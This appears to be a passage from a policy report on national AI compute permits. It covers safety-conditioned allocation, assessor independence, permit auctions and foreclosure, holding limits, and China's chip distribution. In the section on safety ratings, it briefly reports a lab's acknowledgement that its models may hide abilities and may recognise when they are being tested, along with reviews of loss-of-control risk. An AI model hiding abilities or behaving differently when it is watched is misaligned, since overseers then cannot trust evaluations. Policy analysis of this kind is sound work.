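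In the model, the value of services also grows with the square root of compute, so customers who give up about 22% of their compute lose 11.5% of the value. The compute they give up is enough to raise the safety share from 5% to almost 15%. If the lab does more of the safety work early, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a more optimistic version.

The answer changes if research starts with much more than half of the compute. Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Such a lab would give up less by taking compute from capability research, even if customers could use all the compute this freed.

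AI Futures Project's minimums would take far more from research than Gan's regulator allows. Under Gan's formula, cutting the research share from 50% to 5% would delay the end of the period by about 15 months. AI Futures Project assumes that safety work would advance capability as much as another 5% of compute would, which reduces the delay to about 10 months.

Gan's model is probably too favourable to safety research. It assumes the danger ends once the most capable AI exists, and it sets the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Nobody has measured how much a unit of safety compute reduces the risk of losing control. The model also assumes regulators can see and enforce the division of compute.

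### Europe's penalty for ignoring advice

The European Union already makes some free carbon permits conditional on good practice. Under a 2023 law, a plant loses 20% of its free permits if it doesn't make the energy savings an audit recommended. The European Commission's *Guidance on conditionality of free allocation on implementation of energy efficiency improvement* (2024) requires an independent verifier to confirm that the work is finished. A plant that finishes the work late can recover permits in later years.

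The exemptions are generous. A plant can ignore any recommendation that would take more than three years to pay for itself or cost more than half the annual value of the permits at stake. Under the same rules, Lab A would risk losing 0.86 million permits, worth about $2.6 billion a year, and could refuse any safety measure costing more than $1.3 billion. The three-year test would work even worse for AI. Energy savings lower a company's bills, but many safety measures earn nothing, so a lab could refuse almost all of them.

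*EU Emissions Trading System* (2026), a fact sheet from the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, concludes that the conditions have so far given industry very little incentive to cut emissions. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed stricter ones. A plant would receive 80% of its free permits after officials approved its investment plan, and the other 20% only after it made the investment and significantly reduced its emissions. Clean Air Task Force objects that a company that never invests would normally keep the 80%.

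Conditions of this kind are also hard to agree on. They had become the main dispute among member countries within days of the proposal, according to *EU countries clash over free carbon permits in ETS overhaul* (Makuch, 2026). Some governments fear the conditions will drive companies out of Europe. The proposal needs approval from EU lawmakers and member states to become law (Xinhua, *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden*, 2026).

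Withholding permits would be more wasteful in a compute scheme than in a carbon scheme. A company can still use a carbon permit it receives five years late, but nobody can store computing time. The government could rent the withheld permits to other users and pay the income to the lab once it had kept its promises.

### Whether safety ratings can carry so much money

Weights and penalties would make billions of dollars depend on a judgement of how safe a lab is. Several assessments published in 2026 give an idea of how reliable such judgements are.

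Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight separate claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. It acknowledges that the company may underestimate the models' hidden abilities and how often they recognise that they are being tested.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

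A lab could earn a good safety rating, and extra compute with it, because its models are weak. If it then used that compute to train a stronger model, the reason for the rating would no longer hold. Evaluators would therefore have to rate the lab's precautions separately from its models' abilities, and the precautions were the part that METR found less convincing.

Assessors and companies can also disagree about the same evidence. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a February report, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. By November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's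 early warning threshold. If a permit weight had depended on that threshold, a lot of money would have been at stake in the disagreement.

Outsiders could not easily have settled the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A rival given a worse weight would surely demand to see it.

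Ratings can also be wrong for a long time. Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in a filter against dangerous biological and chemical requests had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog. If Lab A had kept a weight of 1 when a similar mistake should have lowered it to 0.8, it would have received about $1.5 billion worth of extra compute over those eleven months.

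A national scheme would have to compare labs with each other, which is harder than reviewing one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, goes further and suggests numerical scores modelled on bank regulation. The score for a model's potential to do damage is

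training compute × autonomy × reach

where autonomy and reach are fractions of the highest levels in the industry. Another score counts hours of expert testing, with more credit for independent testers and better access. A thousand hours of independent testing would count in full if the testers could examine the model's internals, but as only 200 hours if they had ordinary public access.

Mehta calls the access weights placeholders and warns that a heavily tested model is not always safer. The scores would help decide which models need closer inspection, but they are too crude to justify moving a million machines from one lab to another. Weights between 0.95 and 1.05 would be easier to defend, though even those would make a difference of about $1 billion a year to a lab with 3.4 million permits.

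### Audited disclosures of compute use

A lab's use of compute is easier to check than its safety. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between research, safety work and customers, and that independent auditors verify the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that a company's known machines do what it claims and that it has no hidden ones. A permit system would help them detect hidden machines, because inspectors would already be counting the country's chips.

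*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a procedure for disclosing how a company uses its compute. The company logs every job with its user, chip type and number of hours. AI systems and human reviewers then decide whether each job helped make models more capable, and the company publishes the totals. In an example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 19% to customers, 4% to filters against misuse and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle.

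Larsen and Dean count a job as capability research if it improves capability at all, even when it also improves safety. They admit they have no precise definition and many cases are unclear. These cases matter more as the limit gets tighter. Under the 15% cap on capability research that they discuss, a lab that disguised another 5% of its compute as safety work would increase its capability research by a third. Under AI Futures Project's 5% remainder, the same deception would double the lab's capability research.

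Disclosures can show how much effort a lab puts into safety, but not what that effort achieves. A lab could use a quarter of its compute on safety experiments that produce no useful findings, and an auditor would still confirm the figure.

### Paperwork, incumbents and captured assessors

Labs will produce whatever evidence earns them permits, and documents are easier to produce than safer models. Europe's plan-based conditions have this weakness, and so would a score that counted hours of testing. Governments can reduce it by withholding part of the reward until a lab has delivered results, and by testing models without warning. But catastrophes are rare, so a lab with poor safeguards could deliver good results for years.

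Safety conditions may also protect large companies from small ones. If an assessment costs $50 million, Lab A pays about $12 per permit, while a newcomer with 10,000 permits pays $5,000 per permit, which is more than the annual rent. Behn and his co-authors found a similar effect in banking, where large banks gained from the model-based rules at small banks' expense. Belfield and Mehta would both reserve the heaviest requirements for the largest developers. This makes sense because a small developer can do less damage, but labs would then try to stay just below the threshold or split themselves up.

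The assessors may be too close to the labs. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants. Some of its staff have close social ties to lab employees, METR shares a building with some of those employees, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review, although it removed nothing.

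METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which suggests that these ties have not silenced it, but no permits depended on those reviews. AI Futures Project expects companies to pressure assessors and thinks it is hard to build an institution that can resist. It proposes averaging the estimates of several assessors and giving each assessor the same weight for every company.

It also matters who chooses and pays the assessor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors rechecked their work. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions. A compute agency could copy the funding and the random assignment.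 Rechecking would be harder, because a second AI assessor can offer only another judgement, not a repeat measurement like an inspector's at a chimney.

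## Effects on competition among AI developers

All AI labs can grow at once as long as chipmakers keep expanding production. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a lab could double its compute that year and still lose share. Under a fixed national allowance, a lab can add compute only if another user gives some up. Labs can still get more work out of each chip with better software, but every lab has that option.

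A fixed compute allowance makes it easier for a lab to hold back a competitor. If labs hoard chips, chipmakers can make more, but the number of permits is fixed. Buying a permit lets a lab run a chip and stops anyone else from using that permit, and the lab may be willing to pay for both effects.

### Bidding to keep a rival out

The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery analysed this kind of purchase in 1982. They wrote about patents, but the reasoning also fits a block of permits just large enough to let one newcomer into the market. Suppose a lab with no competitors earns 100 a year. If a newcomer gets the block, the two labs compete on price and earn 40 each. The newcomer will therefore pay at most 40 for the block. The incumbent will pay up to 60, the difference between earning 100 alone and 40 alongside a rival. In general, the incumbent wins if

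monopoly profit − incumbent's profit with a rival > newcomer's profit

or, put another way, if the monopoly profit exceeds the two firms' combined profits as rivals. It usually does when their products are similar, because competition lowers prices and leaves more money with customers. The incumbent doesn't have to be better at AI than the newcomer, or have any use for the extra permits.

The US Department of Justice (2013) made the same argument about radio spectrum in a filing to the FCC. It distinguished a licence's "use value", the revenue from using the spectrum, from its "foreclosure value", the gain from keeping it away from competitors. It warned that a large carrier might buy spectrum and leave it idle. The Department expected smaller rivals to make the best use of new licences, unless there was compelling evidence that the leading carriers were short of capacity and already using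 their spectrum efficiently.

A bid does not show which kind of value motivated it. According to PolicyTracker, a spectrum research service, Verizon accounted for 89% of the money in the FCC's 2026 auction, and the price per unit of spectrum was far above the American average, but Verizon may simply have needed the capacity.

Gilbert and Newbery's result depends on assumptions that a compute auction may not meet. If the two labs' models were different enough for the incumbent to earn 60 and the newcomer 50, the incumbent would bid at most 40 for the block and lose. It would also lose if the government sold two blocks and the newcomer needed only one, because the incumbent would have to buy both and could pay only 30 for each. If three established labs each stood to lose 20 from the newcomer's arrival, none would pay more than 20 alone, and each would hope another lab bought the block. The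 blogger osewalrus adds in *Foreclosure Value Is A Thing. Deal* that foreclosure doesn't affect an auction's outcome when all the bidders are equally short of spectrum.

As Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a small lead in the model is also enough to guarantee winning the patent. This fits an auction better than research. But the newcomer would still be outbid even if its success were uncertain. If it had an even chance of success, its highest bid would fall to 20, while the incumbent's would fall only to 30.

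Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that the argument also assumes the winner cannot sell the patent. If it can, an outsider that is better at research always wins the race, because it can sell the patent to the incumbent afterwards. In a government sale of permits, a newcomer that won the block for 40 could likewise resell it to the incumbent for up to 60. Both would gain, but customers would still have only one supplier.

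### A ceiling on each lab's share

A holding limit caps the share of permits one firm may hold. In the earlier auction example, the government sells 8.5 million permits, which are worth $20,000 each to Lab A, $18,000 to Lab B, $12,000 to Lab C and $9,000 to newcomers. Under a 40% limit, Labs A and B can buy only 3.4 million each. Lab C buys the remaining 1.7 million, and the price falls from $18,000 to $12,000.

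The table compares this with the open auction, a reserve of 1 million permits that only newcomers may buy, and grandfathering without trade. Permits are in millions and money is in billions of dollars a year. Concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, with the newcomers counted as one firm. A monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

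| Rule | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Newcomers | Value to holders | Revenue | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open auction | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 163 | 153 | 5,160 |
| 40% limit | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0 | 149.6 | 102 | 3,600 |
| Newcomers' reserve | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 154 | 144 | 4,460 |
| Grandfathering | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 147 | 0 | 3,370 |

The limit lowers concentration considerably, but it reduces the permits' value to their holders by $13.4 billion and the government's revenue by $51 billion. Most of the lost revenue goes to the two labs that the limit restrains. Lab A's gain after paying for its permits rises from $10 billion to $27.2 billion, and Lab B's from nothing to $20.4 billion, because they can no longer bid up the price against each other. A minimum price above $12,000 would recover some of that revenue but shut out Lab C, the only firm that the limit lets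 in.

Newcomers still get nothing under the limit because they cannot pay $12,000 a permit. The reserve lets them buy permits at $9,000 each and reduces value and revenue by less than the limit does, but it leaves Lab A as large as before. A government that wants both a third established lab and some new ones would need both rules.

The $13.4 billion loss also assumes that every bid reflects use value alone. If more than about $8,400 of Lab A's $20,000 bid was foreclosure value, moving permits from Lab A to Lab C would increase the total value of their use. The calculation leaves out any benefit to customers from lower prices, which would reduce that threshold. But officials would not know how much of Lab A's bid was foreclosure value, so they would have to set the limit without knowing whether it did more good than harm.

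### Spectrum caps and reserved licences

From 1994 the FCC limited how much spectrum one mobile company could hold in an area. It dropped the cap in 2003, and by the end of 2005 mergers had reduced the number of national carriers from six to four. Other factors, such as the cost of building new networks, also encouraged those mergers.

In 2011 the Department of Justice sued to stop AT&T from buying T-Mobile, and the companies abandoned the deal. Within about a year, T-Mobile was offering new kinds of phone plan to attract AT&T's customers. The Department then asked the FCC to make sure that smaller national carriers could buy low-frequency spectrum, which reaches further in the countryside and into buildings. It repeated the request in a letter (Department of Justice, 2014). The FCC reserved part of its 2016–17 auction of former television frequencies for carriers with little low-frequency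 spectrum, and T-Mobile spent about $8 billion there, more than any other bidder. But in 2020 T-Mobile bought Sprint, which reduced the number of national carriers from four to three. The reserve had helped T-Mobile compete, but only merger control could have kept four national carriers in the market.

Britain had more success reserving a 3G licence for a newcomer. The winner paid about £4.4 billion in 2000, while Vodafone paid almost £6 billion for a licence of similar size. The newcomer became the network Three, which competed independently until it merged with Vodafone in 2025.

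Canada's experience was mixed. In 2008 it reserved licences for new mobile companies and barred the winners from selling them to the large carriers for five years. The cable company Shaw bought some, never built a mobile network with them, and sold them in 2015 to Rogers, one of the large carriers. If a compute permit had a similar temporary resale ban, a newcomer could buy a reserved permit for $9,000, wait for the ban to end, and sell it to Lab B for twice as much. A permanent ban would leave failed newcomers holding permits they couldn't sell, so it would be better to let newcomers sell only to other newcomers, or back to the government at the price they paid.

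### Tradable fishing quotas

Fisheries offer a longer record of what happens when companies can trade shares of a fixed total. Under a catch share programme, the government sets the total catch each year and gives fishing businesses percentages of it, usually based on their past catches. The United States has created 17 of these programmes since 1990.

*Fair Shares* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of four fishery quota systems, found that many limits on how much quota one holder could have came too late. The clam fishery off the mid-Atlantic coast began with no limit. In the Gulf of Mexico, the authorities set the limit at the largest share that anyone had received at the start, so nobody had to give anything up. A government that introduced a holding limit for compute several years after the first allocation would be under similar pressure to set it at whatever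 the largest lab already had.

The clam fishery also shows how leasing can hide concentration. A 2009 government study found that ownership of surfclam quota was only mildly concentrated, but a few large businesses leased so much of it from others that its use was highly concentrated.

In New England, the number of boats making fishing trips for cod and similar species fell by 37% in the first five years of the programme. The smallest boats were the most likely to stop fishing and lease out their quota. The decline had begun before the programme, so Spiegel and colleagues are right to be cautious about the cause, and a smaller fleet can be more efficient. By 2022 Blue Harvest, which belonged to a private investment firm, owned 12% of the permitted catch, within the 15.5% limit. Nobody knows how much more it leased. It went bankrupt in 2023, owing money to more than 2,200 creditors.

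In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld a much stricter limit, which allowed no business more than 2.7% of the quota for a group of Pacific coast fish. A seafood company had argued that a limit aimed only at market power would have been higher, but the court accepted the lower one because the law also told officials to consider small boats and fishing communities. If Congress wanted a compute limit low enough to protect small developers, it would need to write similar aims into the law.

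Quota ownership has also become more concentrated in New Zealand. Stewart, Moriarity and Yandle, in *Consolidation and control in the New Zealand quota managed inshore fishery*, measured this by counting companies with common directors as one, because related companies can look like competitors in a list of quota owners.

### Rented compute and labs' ties to chip owners

Leasing is far more common in AI than in most fisheries. If the 40% limit covered only the permits a lab held in its own name, Lab A could keep its 3.4 million H100-equivalents and rent another 1.6 million from cloud companies with permits, returning to 5 million without breaking the rule. The limit therefore has to count all the compute a lab uses, including rented machines.

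The limit on permit holdings also has to account for who controls whom. If Lab B secretly controlled Lab C in the example, the two would together hold 60% of the permits despite the 40% limit. Concentration would be 5,200 instead of 3,600, slightly worse than in the open auction.

Chip owners fully control few of the leading labs, but they often have partial ties to them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three of these ties in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. The labs had agreed to spend a large part of the money on their investors' cloud services, and got discounted computing in return. FTC staff noted that a cloud company with a stake in one lab might limit computing for other labs.

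Some of the evidence came from the companies' internal documents. One cloud company wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, and that this encouraged hoarding. Another document, from 2023, described start-ups that needed chips for short periods but could not get them because they could not commit to long contracts.

Switching suppliers can also be slow. Amazon and Google rent out some AI chips only through their own clouds, so a lab that leaves may have to rewrite software. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that OpenAI was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their partnership began.

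The ties between AI labs and cloud companies involve very large amounts of compute. According to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026), the data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana appears to have more computing power than all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined. If permits belonged to chip owners, a lab that fell out with its main supplier might not find another cloud company with enough spare permits to take it on. If permits belonged to users, the lab could take them elsewhere, though it would still have to find machines.

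### What competition authorities have found

No authority had broken up any of these partnerships by late 2026. The FTC's staff study did not assess whether any company had acted illegally.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI counted as a merger. The agency can review a deal only if one company gains a higher level of control over another. It concluded that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019, according to the law firm Macfarlanes. In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the agency found that this influence had not become actual control, partly because OpenAI had come to rely less on Microsoft for compute, as CIO Dive reported. The agency added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns, according to a statement quoted in Verdict's *CMA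 closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*. It also reviewed four other partnerships, including Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and none led to an in-depth investigation, according to the law firm Weil.

A permit scheme could overturn the reasoning in the Microsoft case. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft by renting compute from more suppliers, but if it could run its models only under Microsoft's permits, Microsoft's influence might become control without either company signing a new contract.

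Regulators have since looked at other parts of the industry. In June 2026 the European Commission was about to issue preliminary findings that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services are "gatekeepers", platforms that face extra duties under an EU law, according to *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers* (Stan, 2026). The duties would make it easier for cloud customers to switch providers. In October the US Justice Department was looking into whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, would give the chipmaker control over how those models reach users (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

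That purchase also shows a gap in merger law. The EU usually reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) explains that Hugging Face's annual revenue, only about $150 million, is too low for a normal EU review. A start-up with many permits and few customers would also fall below the threshold. A compute law could instead require approval for any deal that transfers more than a set number of permits.

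### Whether fewer rivals would race less

Some people who fear dangerous AI might prefer fewer competitors, because a lab that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to cut its safety tests short. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in 2013 and found that adding teams can increase the danger. In their model, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's progress. A public register of permits would give labs some of that knowledge.

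A holding limit could make the race fiercer by making the labs more equal. In some of the patent races that Fudenberg and colleagues describe, a firm with even a small lead can behave like a monopolist. In races where no firm can pull ahead, all of them compete hard until one succeeds. The 40% limit turns Lab A's lead of 5 million to 3.5 million into a tie at 3.4 million.

Nobody has tested these models on AI labs under a cap. The cap itself would slow the race, since no lab could win by building the most data centres. A lab with no rivals at home might still hurry, though, because it would face labs in other countries. Bornstein and Bedi raise a different danger, that if only a few companies can build the most capable AI, nobody may be able to check them. With several labs, a regulator can compare their safety practices, and customers and staff can leave a careless one.

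In 2026 AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of already agreeing to slow down, at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

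Others think the law may already allow enough cooperation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing rules can distinguish narrow safety agreements from collusion or whether the agencies need to give clearer guidance.

A national cap would make much of this dispute unnecessary, because the government would set the pace and the labs would not have to agree on one. If AI still advanced too fast, the government could lower the total or limit the share of compute that labs use for capability research. Either would slow the labs more predictably than letting one or two of them buy out the rest, without giving the survivors a monopoly that is hard to reverse. A government that wanted to merge the labs into one national project could decide that separately and openly, instead of letting it happen through permit sales.

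## How China's government distributes computing power

China's AI companies cannot get as many advanced chips as they want, even though the country has no cap on compute. American export controls keep out the best foreign chips, and Chinese factories make too few of their own. The government influences who gets these chips, but no single office allocates them.

| Decision | Who makes it | Main evidence |
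|---|---|---|
| Where large data centres go | National planners, then provinces and companies | Published plans |
| Who pays less for rented compute | City governments | Published rules |
| Who may import Nvidia chips | Washington first, then regulators in Beijing | Mostly unnamed sources |
| Who gets Huawei's chips | Huawei, perhaps with official direction | Public tenders and unnamed sources |
| What to train and sell | Companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek | Their products and statements |

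### Planning where data centres go

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, launched "East Data, West Computing" in 2022. About 80% of the country's compute was then in the crowded east, while 70% of its renewable energy was in the west. The plan created eight computing hubs containing ten clusters of data centres, according to China Briefing's *Eastern Data, Western Computing*. Data centres in the hubs were supposed to fill at least 65% of their racks and use no more than about 1.2 times as much electricity in total as their computers did, according to BestHub, a technology site.

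By the end of March 2026, China had 1.88 million petaFLOPS of AI computing capacity, more than 80% of it in the eight hubs, according to official figures reported by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do in the 16-bit arithmetic that the official figure uses, so the total is about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies had little more than a million H100-equivalents three months earlier, so the official count may include older chips or machines that Epoch AI leaves out.

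The 80% figure makes the programme look more successful at moving compute west than it has been, because three of the eight hubs are in the east, around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities near Hong Kong. Irene and Nick of the newsletter ChinaTalk note in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* that the eastern provinces of Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu topped a 2025 official ranking. They think the planners misjudged the costs. The Commission justified the move by saying electricity can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. But chips and construction make up most of the full cost of an AI data centre, and ChinaTalk estimates that electricity is only about 5% of the three-year total for a large one.

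Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) are more positive, arguing in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that the policy, along with demand from big technology companies, is now moving the industry inland. Both accounts could be right, because the west started from a small base. Qingyang, a hub city in the north-western province of Gansu, had passed 100,000 petaFLOPS by the end of 2025, about 5% of the national total. The provincial government expected it to exceed 150,000 in 2026, according to China Daily.

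Public investment in the hubs came to a modest 43.5 billion yuan ($6.1 billion) over two years, according to Construction Briefing's *China invests $6.1 billion in data centre projects*, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu made $20 billion of capital investments in the second quarter of 2026 alone, by Everlyn and colleagues' figures. The industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030, according to Hart's (2026) *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*. If both figures use the same arithmetic, that is about five times the March 2026 total, or growth of roughly 40% a year, which is far slower than the recent growth of the world's stock.

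### Vouchers and cheap electricity

City governments subsidise compute with vouchers that pay part of a company's bill for renting chips. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that at least 17 cities had promised vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each. Shenzhen's scheme covers up to half of a contract for training compute, or 60% for start-ups, with a limit of 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) per applicant and a budget of up to 500 million yuan a year. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan (about $84 million) of vouchers in July 2025. If an H100-equivalent costs $13,000 a year to rent, Shanghai's vouchers would pay half the bill for about 13,000 of them for a year.

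Each city sets its own conditions, but applicants usually have to be registered there and rent from a provider the city has approved. The company also has to pay the other half of the rental cost, which excludes the poorest start-ups. Cities announce budgets far more often than they report how much companies have claimed, so uptake is largely unknown.

When the supply of chips is fixed, vouchers only help some users outbid others, as a discount for newcomers would in a permit auction. If every bidder had a voucher for half the price, the price would double, so nobody would get more chips and the whole subsidy would go to the seller.

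Provinces have also used electricity prices to steer companies towards Chinese chips, which need more power for the same work. The Financial Times reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

### Approvals for Nvidia's chips

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China, giving it less computing power than its best chips to comply with American export rules. The American government blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July China's internet regulator announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip.

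That announcement is public, but most accounts of what officials told Chinese buyers are not based on published orders. Bloomberg reported in August that the government had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In November Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese chips. Even if these reports are accurate, it is unclear how much the guidance reduced sales. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Chinese companies also showed little interest in another weakened Nvidia chip, the RTX 6000D, because they hoped Washington would allow better ones.

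Washington allowed sales of a better chip, the H200, and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 100,000 chips each. The buyers also needed Beijing's permission. In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why, according to two unnamed people cited in The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials had not settled the total, but it might be less than 200,000. Analysts told Feng (*Game-changer?*, 2026) that the government wanted to relieve a shortage of training chips without giving up its aim of self-sufficiency.

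The first deliveries were much smaller. ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 chips each, and Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside mainland China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Regulators suggested Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

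By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips would equal more than half the AI compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October, which would buy only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Either most of the stored chips had not yet been sold or the count is too high. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the chips and did not explain why.

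The buyers named in these reports were large companies and one famous lab. Officials published no criteria, so smaller developers could not find out whether they might qualify. South Korea's contest for chips had faults, but it gave teams scores they could dispute.

Nvidia is doing some of the rationing. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to report how many RTX PRO 5500 cards they planned to buy, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). The card is meant for workstations, and American rules allow its sale. Stan writes, citing Reuters, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent then ordered more than 3 million, mainly for inference. One source said Nvidia could make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027, and another said the company had warned partners they might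 get only 5 to 10% of what they requested. The orders therefore probably overstate demand, as requests for free supercomputer time do.

### Who gets Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, and 600,000 of the older 910B. The 910C was sold out by August, according to Liang (2026) in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China, but Nvidia's H200 supply gap*. In September Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips worldwide because it could not meet demand at home, Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

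Export controls limit Huawei's production as well as China's imports. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. Huawei's main bottleneck is the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory available in 2026, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028.

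Officials may have their greatest influence before chips are made, by deciding which companies can use the factories. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which is partly state-owned, makes most of China's advanced chips. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported in November 2025 that the government had begun to intervene in how SMIC's output was divided and was giving priority to Huawei. If the report is right, rival chip designers get less factory capacity, and their customers have fewer alternatives to Huawei.

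Huawei then has to divide its chips between its customers and its own data centres. Its campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the site's compute. They inferred its power capacity from the cooling equipment on and around the buildings, then assumed that Huawei had filled the racks with the chips it was selling a few months before each building opened. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. By the same estimate, Horinger had received 11% of all 910C chips by August.

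State-owned telecom companies buy through public tenders, which makes their share easier to trace. In 2024, China Mobile awarded contracts worth about 19 billion yuan for nearly 8,000 AI servers to companies that build servers around Huawei's chips. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, has worked with Huawei for years, and Nagar and Eaves note that Huawei trained some of its Pangu models on the laboratory's supercomputers.

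Much less is certain about private labs. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people who say DeepSeek's chief executive told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Hart mentions a reported DeepSeek plan to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. None of this shows how Huawei ranks its customers or whether officials tell it whom to serve first.

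### Idle data centres and the national network

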